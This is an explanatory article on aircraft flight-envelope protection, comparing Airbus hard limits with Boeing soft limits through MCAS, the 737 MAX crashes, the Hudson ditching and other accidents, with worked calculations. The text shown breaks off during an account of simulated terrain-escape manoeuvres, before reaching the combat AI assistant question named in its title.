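# Hard and soft flight-envelope protection, the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, and when a combat AI assistant may overrule its pilot

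## The controls, limits and terms a reader needs

Flight-envelope protection consists of control-system functions that help keep an aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speed, angle of attack, load and attitude within which it can fly safely. Manufacturers disagree about whether the pilot's command or the flight computers' should reach the control surfaces when the pilot is about to leave that range. Airbus airliners prevent the pilot from exceeding set limits, which is called hard protection. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners make the controls heavier near the limits but let a pilot who applies enough force exceed them, which is called soft protection.

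The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) differed from hard and soft protection in that it added nose-down commands of its own rather than stopping or resisting the pilot. In two accidents, false data from a sensor caused it to do so repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) reports in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

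A combat AI assistant is software, usually with learned components, that advises a combat pilot or carries out flying and mission tasks. It may only display suggestions, but an assistant that can move the controls can also overrule the pilot.

### Angle of attack, stall and load factor

The angle of attack (AoA) is the angle between the oncoming air and a straight line through the wing from its front edge to its back edge. It is easy to confuse with pitch attitude, the angle of the nose to the horizon, but an aircraft sinking fast can have a level nose and a high angle of attack.

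Lift and drag increase with the angle of attack up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift drops, and the wing stalls. The FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness*, a fact sheet for private pilots, attributes stalls to exceeding the critical angle, not to flying too slowly. A wing can therefore stall at any airspeed, in any attitude and at any power setting.

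Pilots cannot see this angle directly, and many cockpits do not display it. Aircraft measure it with small vanes that turn to line up with the airflow. The 737 MAX has two, one on each side of the forward fuselage, according to the KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the Lion Air crash. Much of automatic protection depends on readings from such vanes.

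Load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, in units of g. Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, gives two reasons to care about it: too much load can bend or break the aircraft, and a higher load factor raises the speed at which the wing stalls. The size of that second effect follows from a short calculation. In a level turn at bank angle φ, only the vertical part of the lift carries the weight, so the load factor is

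n = 1 / cos φ

Lift at a fixed angle of attack grows with the square of airspeed, so stall speed grows with the square root of the load factor n. At 60 degrees of bank, cos φ is one half, n is 2, and the stall speed is √2 (about 1.41) times its value in straight flight. This matches the 40 percent increase in guidance from GAJSC, a US committee on the safety of private flying. A hard turn brings the aircraft closer to both its aerodynamic and its structural limits.

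### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail, and the elevator is the hinged surface along its rear edge. When the pilot pulls the control column back, the rear edge of the elevator goes up, the air pushes the tail down, and the nose rises.

Pilots must pull or push steadily to hold the elevator away from neutral, and trim removes that effort. Small aircraft usually do this with a tab on the elevator. Most jet transports pivot the entire stabilizer, according to *Flight Controls*, a chapter in an FAA handbook for pilots. On the 737 MAX, one electric motor moves the stabilizer in response to switches on the pilots' control wheels and to automatic functions. The crew can also turn the stabilizer by hand, with wheels on the console between the seats. According to KNKT, the stabilizer has about 17 degrees of travel, shown on a cockpit indicator in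 units of one degree, with zero as full nose-down trim.

The elevator is quick and comparatively small, whereas the stabilizer is slow and large. In ordinary flight this division of labour works well, but it has an awkward consequence when the stabilizer ends up in the wrong place. Let i and δ be the angles through which the stabilizer and the elevator have moved from a trimmed position, and V the airspeed. As an approximation, the extra turning effect on the nose is proportional to

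V² × (a·i + b·δ)

where a and b are the effects of one degree of each surface. To cancel a stabilizer movement of i, the pilot needs an elevator movement of −(a/b)·i. Since the elevator is only part of the tail surface, b is smaller than a, and each degree of stabilizer costs more than one degree of elevator. The elevator reaches its stop sooner or later, and past that point no pull on the column is enough to hold the nose up. The pilot's arms may give out before then, because the 737's control forces rise with airspeed.

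Airliners have got into this condition in both directions. Niedermeier and Lambregts's *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* describes an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast near Perpignan in 2008, during an acceptance flight at the end of a lease. The crew let the aircraft slow with the engines at idle, and the automatic trim moved the stabilizer to its full nose-up stop. The aircraft stalled, and the control system switched to a simpler mode without automatic trim. The pilot applied take-off thrust and pushed the stick fully forward. The stick and elevator then stayed at their nose-down stops for 25 seconds, while the nose rose from 8 to 58 degrees. Thrust also contributed, since engines mounted under the wing tend to push the nose up, and the French investigators cited both thrust and the stabilizer.

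In the 737 MAX accidents, the mistrim was nose-down. The FAA found that repeated MCAS commands had moved the stabilizer so far that the crews could not counter it with the elevator alone.

### Fly-by-wire and control laws

In older aircraft, cables, pulleys and hydraulic valves connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. The pilot feels the air pushing back, but the mechanism does not prevent a stall or excessive speed. Fly-by-wire replaces the mechanical connection with electrical signals that normally pass through computers, which makes it practical to limit a pilot's command before it reaches the surfaces.

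A control law is the rule a flight computer uses to turn pilot inputs and sensor readings into control-surface movements. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, gives an example from Airbus. In normal flight, the sidestick commands a load factor rather than an elevator angle, so the same stick movement produces the same g at any speed. With the stick at neutral, the computers hold 1 g.

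Aircraft of this type have several control laws and fall back to simpler ones when sensors or computers fail. In the Airbus sequence, some protections disappear at the intermediate stage, and all are gone in Direct Law, where the control surfaces follow the stick directly. A hard limit therefore holds only while the control law containing it is active.

The 737 MAX is relevant here because its flight control computers run control laws, even though a mechanical link still connects the column to the elevator. One of these laws, MCAS, moves the stabilizer.

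### Five things automation can do

It helps to arrange automatic functions by how far each one comes between the pilot's hand and the control surface.

1. Inform. The pilot gets a light, a sound or a shaking control column, and the surfaces go on following the pilot alone.
2. Resist. The controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough still gets the full movement.
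3. Limit. The computer carries out the pilot's command up to a set value and ignores the rest.
4. Insert a command briefly. The automation moves a surface without any pilot command to do so, and then stops or reverses the movement.
5. Insert commands repeatedly. The automation acts again and again, and unless the pilot fully removes each movement, the next one adds to it.

Airbus protection mostly limits the pilot's commands, although Niedermeier and Lambregts note that its high-speed protection also inserts a nose-up command. Boeing protection on the 777 resists the pilot's commands. SKYbrary quotes the design philosophy behind it, under which the pilot's ability to leave the normal envelope "is not precluded". Boeing designed MCAS to insert a command at high angle of attack and remove it once the angle fell, but when a sensor was stuck at a false high value, MCAS inserted one command after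 another.

The largest step on this ladder is from limiting the pilot's commands to inserting new ones. A limit can only reduce what the pilot has asked for, while an inserted command can move the aircraft even when the pilot isn't moving the controls.

Real systems sometimes blur the line between limiting a pilot's commands and inserting new ones. In 2000 an Airbus A340 was cruising at 36,000 feet over the North Atlantic when turbulence triggered its high-angle-of-attack protection. This protection is nominally a limit, but once active it changes the control law so that a neutral stick commands a fixed angle of attack instead of a steady flight path. The pilots left the stick alone for 18 seconds. Meanwhile, a related function had commanded go-around thrust, and the aircraft climbed to 38,400 feet, at up to about 6,000 feet per minute, coming dangerously close to another airliner at 37,000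 feet. To the crew, this must have looked much like an inserted command.

The ladder ranks functions by how much they intrude, not by how dangerous they are. The danger depends a good deal on a function's authority, meaning how far, how fast and how often it may move the controls. A brief inserted command that the pilot can easily counteract may do less harm than a hard limit triggered by a false reading. A nuisance activation is an automatic intervention when the pilot already has the situation under control. It is an irritation if it only turns on a warning light, but it could be fatal if it moves the tail when the aircraft is close to the ground.

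### Override, disconnection and awareness

Whether "the pilot stays in control" involves at least three questions: whether the pilot can override the automation, whether the pilot can switch it off, and whether the pilot knows that it is acting. Arguments about automation often treat these as a single property.

An override is a pilot action that defeats an automatic command immediately, without first switching the system off. Disconnection takes the function out of service. Ordinary autopilots allow both, and the FAA handbook chapter lists them separately. On the 777, a pilot who moves the controls against the autopilot overrides it, and the computers then disengage it. A separate switch disconnects the primary flight computers, which also removes envelope protection.

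In principle, pilots of the original 737 MAX could both override and disable MCAS. According to the FAA, the trim switches on the control wheel overrode an MCAS command, and a pair of cutout switches on the centre console disabled the function. But the trim switches overrode only the current command, and MCAS could issue another five seconds after the pilot released them. The cutout switches removed power from the trim motor, so the pilots also lost their own electric trim and had only the hand wheels left. Pulling back on the column, the most natural reaction to a dropping nose, normally interrupts nose-down trim. KNKT explains that Boeing suppressed this interruption while MCAS was active because MCAS could not have worked otherwise.

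So a system can have an override and an off switch and still leave the pilot in a difficult position. The A340 crew, by contrast, could have got out of the protection with only a slight forward push on the stick, but according to Niedermeier and Lambregts, they did not realise that it was active. No sound or text message alerted them, and the turbulence masked the signs on their instruments.

The FAA's *Draft AC 25.671-X* (2022), proposed guidance on certifying flight control systems, lists "control authority awareness" as a separate provision, alongside those on system failures and modes of operation.

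Displaying information does not ensure that the crew will act on it, though. At Perpignan the main flight display showed a message to trim by hand, and the trim wheels beside the pilots had turned as the stabilizer moved. Neither pilot touched the trim before the aircraft hit the sea. The investigators attributed this partly to habit, because the crew had always had automatic trim and, under stress, did not switch to flying without it.

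## How Airbus hard limits work

The Perpignan crew was used to automatic trim because Airbus airliners spend nearly all their time in normal law, the control law that applies when the flight computers and sensors are working. Normal law also contains the hard limits. According to Airbus, it introduced these limits on the A320 in 1988 and has made them standard on its later airliners. Much of the public detail comes from training material. *Airbus Control Laws*, by Albright, reproduces long passages of a 2005 Airbus manual for A330 and A340 pilots, which is the source of the figures below unless another is cited. Other Airbus types work in much the same way, but some of the numbers differ.

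### What the stick commands in ordinary flight

The sidestick moves up to 16 degrees forward or back and 20 degrees to either side. Moving it forward or back commands a load factor, or a pitch rate at low speed, and moving it sideways commands a roll rate. When the stick is at neutral, the computers also hold the roll rate at zero, so the aircraft stays on the path the pilot set.

Turns work the same way up to 33 degrees of bank, with the computers adding whatever pitch the turn needs. Beyond that, the pilot has to pull back on the stick to hold altitude, and the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees if the pilot lets go.

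The computers also trim the stabilizer, which removes a cue that the aircraft is slowing down. When a conventional aircraft loses speed, its nose tends to drop, and the pilot has to pull harder or retrim. An Airbus in normal law stays where the pilot pointed it. Fehrm (2019), in the aviation-engineering column *Bjorn's Corner*, explains that if the pilot raises the nose without adding thrust, the aircraft can slow until it stalls, so aircraft with this kind of automatic trim need stall protection. The angle-of-attack limit therefore partly addresses a risk that the control law itself creates.

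### From alpha protection to alpha max

Engineers write angle of attack as alpha, and Airbus names three thresholds after it: alpha prot, alpha floor and alpha max. To see them in order, suppose an aircraft is flying level with its automatic thrust off and engines at idle. As it slows, the wing needs a larger angle of attack to carry the same weight.

At alpha prot, automatic trim stops and the stick switches from commanding a load factor to commanding an angle of attack, the change that surprised the A340 crew. If the pilot leaves the stick alone, the aircraft holds alpha prot and sinks gently. To stay level, the pilot has to keep pulling back with increasing force, which restores some of the feel that automatic trim removed. Any extended speed brakes retract, and the maximum bank angle drops from 67 to 45 degrees.

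If the pilot keeps pulling back, the aircraft reaches alpha floor, and the engines go to full take-off thrust without anyone touching the levers. Here the system adds a command of its own, whereas the limits around it restrict the pilot's commands. The system inhibits alpha floor in some conditions, and the pilot can also disconnect automatic thrust. Without the added thrust, full back stick takes the aircraft to alpha max, just short of the stall, and the control law allows no more.

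Between alpha prot and alpha max, a simplified version of the control law is

α_commanded = α_prot + s(α_max − α_prot)

where s is the stick position, from 0 at neutral to 1 at full aft. Take 12 degrees for alpha prot, 16 for alpha max and 18 for the stall. These numbers are illustrative and belong to no particular aircraft. A neutral stick then commands 12 degrees, half aft 14, and full aft 16. However hard the pilot pulls, the wing keeps 2 degrees in hand. On an unprotected aircraft, the same pull would drive the elevator to its stop and could carry the wing straight through 18.

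The example also shows how little lift the pilot can gain this close to the stall. Suppose lift is proportional to the angle of attack plus 2 degrees, again an illustrative figure. Going from 12 to 16 degrees at constant speed then multiplies lift by 18/14, or about 1.29. An aircraft holding 1 g at alpha prot can therefore pull about 1.3 g with the stick fully back.

The thresholds change with the aircraft's configuration. For example, in the A320 accident described in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2010), alpha prot rose from 8 to 14.5 degrees and alpha max from 11 to 17.5 degrees when the crew extended the flaps.

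The angle-of-attack limit also falls as the aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound, because buffeting starts at smaller angles. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) describes how test crews set the limit. They first fly in direct law, without protection, to find the angle at which buffeting becomes severe enough to deter a pilot. Then they repeat the flights in normal law, up to full back stick, and adjust the protection so the aircraft meets only mild buffeting. A false angle-of-attack reading can still trigger the protection in ordinary flight.

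### The other limits

Normal law also limits load factor, pitch, bank and speed.

| Quantity | Limit in normal law | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g | +2 g to 0 g with slats or flaps out |
| Pitch attitude | 30° nose-up, 15° nose-down | 25° nose-up at low speed |
| Bank angle | 67° | 45° while angle-of-attack or high-speed protection is active |
| Speed | Above the maximum operating speed, the computers add a nose-up demand of up to 1.75 g | About 16 knots above it (or Mach 0.04), the stick loses all nose-down authority |

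The bank limit follows from the load limit. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the load factor is n = 1/cos φ. This is about 2.5 g at 67 degrees, so a steeper level turn would exceed the load limit.

The speed limit is less rigid than the other limits. If the pilot lets go of the stick in a dive, the aircraft slightly overshoots its maximum operating speed and then recovers by itself. If the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the overshoot is large, but the aircraft should still stay below its design dive speed, above which air loads may make it hard to control. The FAA describes the newer A350's system as settling 10 knots below the design dive speed, or Mach 0.02 below it at high altitude, when the pilot holds the stick fully forward.

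Angle of attack and load factor limit the same pull at different speeds. At alpha max, lift grows with the square of airspeed, so the greatest load factor the wing can produce is

n_max = (V / V₁)²

where V₁ is the speed at which a wing at alpha max just carries the aircraft's weight. This reaches 2.5 at 1.58 times V₁. Take V₁ as 120 knots, which is also illustrative. At 150 knots, full back stick yields about 1.6 g, and the angle-of-attack limit is the one that binds. At 250 knots the wing could produce 4.3 g, and the load-factor limit stops it at 2.5. The changeover comes at about 190 knots, but the pilot makes the same movement on either side of it.

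Regulators treat these figures as minimums. In special conditions for the A350, the FAA (2014) requires that the positive limit be no lower than 2.5 g with flaps and slats retracted and 2 g with them extended. The rule prevents an overly strict limiter from restricting the pilot's ability to manoeuvre. Ordinary certification rules offered little guidance on this because they were written for conventional controls.

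By 2023 the FAA had moved from separate conditions for each limit to general ones. Its *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR require that protections not "unduly limit" manoeuvring, conflict with the pilot's control of the flight path, or hinder recovery once the aircraft is outside the protected range. Protections that act at the same time must also not interfere with one another. These requirements are sensible, but "unduly" leaves much to the certifier's judgement.

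### Why Airbus chose limits the pilot cannot exceed

Airbus uses hard limits because warnings have often failed. *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (Airbus, 2023) refers to past accidents in which pilots stalled their aircraft despite several stall warnings. A hard limit doesn't depend on the pilot noticing a warning, believing it and reacting correctly.

Another argument for hard limits is that they let pilots use more of the aircraft's capability. A crew that hears a ground-proximity warning in cloud has to climb at once. Airline pilots seldom think in terms of g, and according to the training manual, they tend to pull hesitantly at first in emergencies and then too aggressively. The hesitation loses height, and the excessive pull that follows risks a stall or an overstressed airframe.

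To avoid terrain in normal law, the pilot pulls the stick fully back and holds it there. The load-factor limit lets the pilot reach the maximum permitted g in the shortest time. As the aircraft slows in the climb, the angle-of-attack limit takes over and keeps the wing near its maximum lift. The pilot doesn't have to judge g or angle of attack while the ground is approaching. Airbus tells crews to use full back stick in such manoeuvres "without any limitation".

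The FAA accepted the reasoning, at least enough to find no regulatory or safety reason to block the design. In its 2014 conditions, it noted that pilots used to load-factor limiting may feel freer to move the stick through its full range, because they know the system protects the structure, the stick is light, and the change from pilot control to limited control is smooth.

The same document also describes how Airbus's limits remove a reserve that pilots have on conventional aircraft. On those aircraft, pilots can pull past the design load over a significant part of the flight envelope, and some have become used to having that reserve for extreme emergencies such as collision avoidance or recovery from an upset.

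Some hard limits take away more useful options than others. A stalled wing loses lift, so a pilot who exceeds the critical angle of attack has nearly always made a mistake, and a well-placed alpha max takes away almost nothing useful as long as the sensors are right. The load-factor limit involves a real trade-off, because at high speed a 3 g pull-up turns the aircraft faster than a 2.5 g one, and a pilot about to hit a mountain might reasonably accept a bent wing. Airbus argues that pilots who can pull straight to 2.5 g in a protected aircraft will usually do better than pilots who pull hesitantly in an unprotected one. That seems plausible for an average crew under surprise, but it doesn't rule out the rare case where the extra half g would have saved the aircraft.

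According to the manual, even the most extreme emergencies don't require pitch attitudes beyond the limits. This is easier to accept for an airliner than for a fighter. Airbus also cites falling accident rates, but a comparison between generations of aircraft has to separate the effect of the limits from that of other improvements.

### When normal law gives way

Pulling fully back can be the best available response while stall protection is active, but if a stall warning sounds, Airbus tells the crew to abandon the manoeuvre and start stall recovery immediately. The aircraft may have dropped into a law without stall protection, where continuing to pull back could crash it.

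The usual sequence is normal law, two versions of alternate law, and then direct law. The causes in the table come mainly from SKYbrary, whose description is based on the A330, and the protections come mainly from the training manual. An air data unit supplies the computers with airspeed, altitude and similar data, and an inertial unit measures attitude and motion.

| Law | Typical causes | What remains |
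|---|---|---|
| Alternate 1 | Fault in one air data unit or one elevator; loss of slat or flap position sensors | Load-factor and bank limits |
| Alternate 2 | Both engines flamed out; faults in two air data or two inertial units; faults in all spoilers | Load-factor limit |
| Direct | Failure of all three inertial units or all three primary computers; faults in both elevators | No limits, only warnings |

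In alternate law, warnings replace the angle-of-attack and speed limits, and the pitch limit is removed. According to SKYbrary, a low-speed function in alternate 1 still pushes the nose down as speed falls, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft won't stall. The aircraft still responds to fore-and-aft stick movements much as before, which helps a crew dealing with a failure but also makes the missing protection harder to feel. In alternate 2, roll is noticeably more sensitive because the stick moves the control surfaces directly.

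Direct law also removes automatic trim and the autopilot. The manual warns that the controls are then powerful and need small inputs at high speed. If direct law is lost too, a mechanical backup lets the crew hold the aircraft steady with the rudder and trim wheel while they try to restore the computers.

The sources disagree about how many failures it takes to lose protection. Airbus says that normal-law protections survive any single system failure, and the manual lists double failures for alternate law and triple failures for direct law. But SKYbrary includes single faults in an elevator or an air data unit among the causes of alternate 1. Differences between aircraft types, or in what counts as one system, may explain some of the disagreement.

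A crew might also want to leave normal law on purpose. Pulling harder on the stick won't do it, because no amount of force gets past the limit. In the terms used earlier, the pilot can't override the protection and can only disconnect it.

777 pilots have a single disconnect switch, but Airbus crews have to switch off individual units. They can do this in flight for some units. In the cockpit recording from the A320 accident that the NTSB investigated, the first officer calls for one flight augmentation computer to be switched off and then on again. Faults in two air data units put an A330 into alternate 2, so switching off two of the three should have the same effect.

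This workaround takes time and knowledge, because the crew must choose the right units. In alternate 2, they lose the limit they wanted to escape, but also the bank and pitch limits and possibly the autopilot. The workaround could save an aircraft at cruising height from a protection acting on false data, but it is of little use to a pilot seconds from the ground.

### The Hudson ditching

One pilot encountered the angle-of-attack protection in exactly that position. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust, and the captain ditched in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

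The aircraft still had its hard limits at that point, partly because the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that can supply electricity, shortly after the bird strike. He did this even though the crew never reached that step in their checklist. The FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, which lists the NTSB's conclusions, credits starting the unit with keeping the aircraft in normal law and preserving its stall protection.

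The crew flew most of the descent at or slightly below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above the stall. The NTSB attributes this partly to workload and stress. Ground-proximity alerts had priority over the audible low-speed warning, and 15 of them sounded between 300 feet and the water. Alpha floor couldn't help either, because there was no thrust to command. An Airbus simulation indicated that the aircraft was in alpha protection from 150 feet down to touchdown.

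Below 100 feet, the captain gradually pulled the stick back to raise the nose and soften the landing. He held it fully back for the last two seconds. By the simplified relation, this should have commanded alpha max, 17.5 degrees. The aircraft touched down at 125 knots with an angle of attack between 13 and 14 degrees, and the NTSB concluded that about 3.5 degrees of margin was unused.

The missing piece is a damping term. An aircraft held at a constant angle of attack tends to fall into a phugoid, a slow oscillation in which it dives and gains speed, then climbs and loses it again. To suppress this, alpha protection reduces the commanded angle when speed is falling or the nose is rising. Writing d for the reduction, the relation becomes

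α_commanded = α_prot + s(α_max − α_prot) − d

In a landing flare without engine power, the nose rises and the speed falls, so d works against the pilot just when he wants the most lift. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes figures from the NTSB's performance study. Over the last seven seconds, the pitch angle rose from 9.5 to 11 degrees and then returned to 9.5, even though the pilot held the stick fully back for the final two seconds.

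Some of the 3.5-degree gap may reflect delay rather than d, because an aircraft takes time to rotate. The simplified relation is also a poor guide to these few seconds, because the actual angle was below even the alpha prot value of 15.5 degrees. But delay doesn't easily explain why the nose came down while the pilot was pulling back as far as he could, and Airbus's simulation confirmed that the control system had weakened his inputs.

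The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, compared with the 3.5 assumed when Airbus certified the A320 for ditching. Average pressure on the fuselage was about twice the certification value, and the rear fuselage broke open and let in water. Using a few more degrees of the available angle of attack may have slowed the descent, since an extra tenth of a g held for one second reduces the descent rate by roughly 3 feet per second. However, the speed was falling, lift increases little with added angle near the stall, and very little time remained.

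The forum post objects that the damping served no purpose just before touchdown, because a phugoid is slow and had no time to develop. The FAA's account, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, states that the protection "inhibited the flare".

The NTSB was more favourable to the system. It found that the protection let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, and that the aircraft delivered the maximum performance available for its weight and configuration. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the 3.5 degrees left unused, unless "available" means available under Airbus's control law. The NTSB attributed the hard touchdown mainly to low airspeed, which had brought the aircraft to a high angle of attack before the flare began.

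The case for the protection is still strong. With no engines, a river in front of him and alarms sounding continuously, the captain pulled the stick to its stop at low speed. In an aircraft without stall protection, that pull could well have stalled the wing a few feet above the water, and the aircraft might have dropped much harder or rolled. He might have pulled less in such an aircraft, but he would then have had to judge for himself how close he was to a stall while already struggling to hold his speed.

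The limit and the damping are separate parts of the control law, so a designer could in principle reduce the damping close to the ground without changing the stall limit. Alpha max worked as Airbus had promised, but the damping reduced the response below that limit. A pilot who knew only the usual description of alpha protection would have expected full back stick to give the most lift the wing could safely produce. Airbus's training courses at the time didn't mention the effect, and the NTSB recommended that they should.

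## How Boeing soft limits work, and how the two approaches compare

On an Airbus in normal law, the computers set the final angle of attack when the pilot pulls the stick fully back. A Boeing 777 pilot can pull into a stall, but the column becomes much harder to pull along the way. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a Boeing engineer's description of the flight controls, calls hard limits "envelope limiting" and soft ones "envelope protection". Bartley counts the 777's bank-angle, stall and overspeed functions as protection, and writes that "none of these features limit the action of the pilot". Boeing later departed from this principle with MCAS.

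### Column, trim and wheel on the 777

Stall and overspeed protection work through the 777's pitch control law. Like the Airbus law, it combines pitch rate and load factor into one quantity, C* ("C-star"), measured here as the change from steady level flight. Boeing adds airspeed. Niedermeier and Lambregts give the result, C*U, as

C*U = C* − K(V − V_ref)

where V is the airspeed, V_ref is a reference speed that the pilot sets with the trim switches, and K is a gain.

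The computers move the elevator until C*U matches what the column commands. In steady flight C* is zero, so the pilot must hold a column command of K(V_ref − V). To fly 10 knots below the reference speed, the pilot must keep pulling. If the pilot lets go, the nose drops and the aircraft speeds up. An Airbus in normal law requires no such sustained pull until it reaches alpha prot.

Normally the pilot removes the pull by trimming the reference speed down to the new airspeed. Stall protection sets a minimum reference speed, below which the pilot can't trim the force away. Closer to the stall, the force also rises more steeply, and the computers stop trimming the stabilizer. As an illustration, say the minimum is 150 knots and each knot below it adds 1 pound of pull, tripling to 3 pounds per knot below 140. The pilot then holds 10 pounds at 140 knots and 40 pounds at 130. Overspeed protection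 works similarly at high speed, where the pilot has to keep pushing to stay above the maximum operating speed.

Bank-angle protection uses motors that turn the control wheel. When the autopilot is flying, these motors move the pilots' controls to match its commands, so the crew can see what it is doing. When a pilot rolls past a preset bank angle, the motors turn the wheel back, and the pilot must apply more force than the motors to keep rolling. Both pilots feel this because their wheels are mechanically linked. An Airbus sidestick, by contrast, doesn't move when the computers restrict a command.

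That difference in hardware may partly explain the difference in philosophy. In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, Rogers (1999) cites unpublished research by Boeing and the research company Calspan. The research suggested that rising force is a poor way to signal a limit on a control with very short travel. Airbus may therefore have had little choice but to use hard limits once it had chosen a sidestick.

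The 777 has no specific protection for load factor. The column gets heavier with airspeed, but Rogers notes that nothing warns the pilot when the aircraft reaches its 2.5 g design limit. Boeing's design isn't purely soft, however, because the 777 can insert a command of its own as well as resist the pilot's. When the thrust of its two engines differs by more than about 10 percent of rated thrust, thrust asymmetry compensation applies rudder automatically.

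### Disconnection, and what changed on the 787

A 777 pilot can push or pull past a soft limit, so the disconnect switch on the overhead panel is useful mainly when the computers malfunction. The switch puts the aircraft in Direct mode, in which simpler electronics pass the pilot's commands straight to the actuators.

The computers automatically enter Secondary mode, which sits between Normal and Direct, after enough failures, such as a total loss of air data. Secondary and Direct modes have no envelope protection, so failures can remove soft limits too. In both modes, the trim switches move the stabilizer directly. The switch to a backup mode may be easier for Boeing pilots to handle because trimming is already part of their job. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a simulator study in which pilots expected a harder transition for crews used to flying without manual trim, since those crews would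 have to relearn it.

The 787 keeps C*U and trimming by reference speed but changes roll control. The 777's wheel works much as it does on a conventional aircraft, so the pilot corrects the bank after a gust tips a wing. On the 787, the wheel commands a roll rate, and the computers hold the bank angle when the pilot lets go. This resembles the Airbus design and leaves the pilot less to correct in rough air.

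### The China Airlines upset

Advocates of soft limits often cite China Airlines Flight 006, whose crew exceeded the design load and survived. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reports that the plane was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific on 19 February 1985 when its outer right engine lost power. The 747SP had conventional controls, without the hard or soft limits of later aircraft.

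At its weight, the aircraft's three-engine cruising altitude was 37,000 feet, but the autopilot held 41,000 feet, and airspeed fell by about a quarter of a knot every second. To keep the wings level against the uneven thrust, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the left. It couldn't move the rudder, and the captain didn't use the pedals. About a minute after the engine failed, the autopilot had turned the wheel as far as it could, 22.9 degrees, and the aircraft began rolling slowly to the right. Fifty seconds later the bank was 23 degrees, and 17 seconds after that it was 64 degrees. The captain had meanwhile disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose himself.

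The aircraft then fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds, completing a full roll with its nose as much as 68 degrees below the horizon. It was in cloud, and the pilots thought their attitude displays had failed. The flight recorder shows peaks of 4.8 g near 30,600 feet and 5.1 g near 19,100 feet. The aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, the captain saw the horizon, and he regained stable flight at 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries. Air loads had torn off the outer parts of both horizontal stabilizers, along with much of the outboard elevators.

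Rogers uses the case as an example of a recovery that needed or used more than 2.5 g. The trade publication Aviation Today reported the same argument in a 1999 article on the two design philosophies, and wrote that the crew passed through 5 g in desperate efforts to recover.

Whether the extra g saved the aircraft depends on how much height it gained. For a pull-out at constant speed V and load factor n, from a dive at angle γ below the horizon, the height lost is

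h = (V²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a true airspeed of 450 knots and a 60-degree dive as rough values for this accident. The aircraft then loses about 5,200 feet at 2.5 g and 2,100 feet at 5 g, a difference of about 3,000 feet. Two such pulls at the lower figure would have cost about 6,000 feet more, and the crew had 9,500 feet left.

This estimate is crude. It overstates the harm a limit would have done because the actual peaks were brief, and it understates the harm if the aircraft would have gained speed during a gentler pull-out. But the flight record also contains little evidence that pulling hard ended the dive. The aircraft fell another 20,000 feet after the 4.8 g peak. At one point the captain's pulling slowed it to about 100 knots or less, far below its stall speed of about 155. He regained control only when he could see which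 way was up. The overload probably didn't save the aircraft, and it tore off much of the tail, which nearly made recovery impossible.

Rogers gives a better example, a simulated upset of a Boeing 727. The recovery peaked at 3.5 to 4 g, lost over 5,000 feet and ended less than 5,000 feet above the ground. By the formula, recovering from a 60-degree dive at 3.75 g instead of 2.5 g loses about 40 percent less height, which could save an aircraft close to the ground.

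The structure would probably tolerate such a pull. Rules require a 50 percent margin over the 2.5 g limit, or about 3.8 g. Rogers calculates that an A320 at a light landing weight would reach the same total load only at 4.9 g, but adds that Airbus's engineering analysis doesn't support using the higher figure.

### Would limits have prevented the upset?

John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, answered the China Airlines argument in Aviation Today. On an A340, he said, low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and traded height for speed before an upset developed. The design was meant to keep aircraft out of situations that need more than 2.5 g.

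The low-speed part of this answer is doubtful. When the 747SP's bank reached 23 degrees, it was still flying at 225 knots, 45 percent above its stall speed. Angle-of-attack limits tighten at high Mach numbers, so protection might have begun earlier than that comparison suggests, but whether it would have begun in time is unclear.

The bank limit looks more relevant. Ten seconds after the aircraft reached 64 degrees of right bank, the captain turned the wheel 59 degrees further to the right, presumably because he had lost track of the aircraft's attitude. An Airbus in normal law would not have rolled past 67 degrees. Its computers can also use more roll control than the 747SP's autopilot, which reached its limit at less than half the wheel movement the captain later used. So Lauber's conclusion is probably right, even if he was wrong about the mechanism.

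However, a soft-protected aircraft would probably also have avoided the upset. A 777's motors would have pushed the wheel to the left against the captain's hands, which might have alerted him to the bank when his instruments had not. Before that, thrust asymmetry compensation could have applied the needed rudder, if the thrust difference exceeded the system's threshold at that height.

The accident therefore isn't evidence that one kind of limit is better than the other. The NTSB attributed it to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The autopilot had masked a growing problem until it could move the controls no further, and the captain then took over an aircraft that was already rolling.

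### Terrain escape in an A330 and a 777

ALPA's committee under Rogers, an airline captain, made a more direct comparison. Its pilots flew simulated terrain-escape manoeuvres in an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle. At the time, airlines commonly taught pilots to apply full thrust and raise the nose at 3 degrees per second, a technique from conventional aircraft. The committee compared this with more aggressive pulls that relied on each aircraft's protections.

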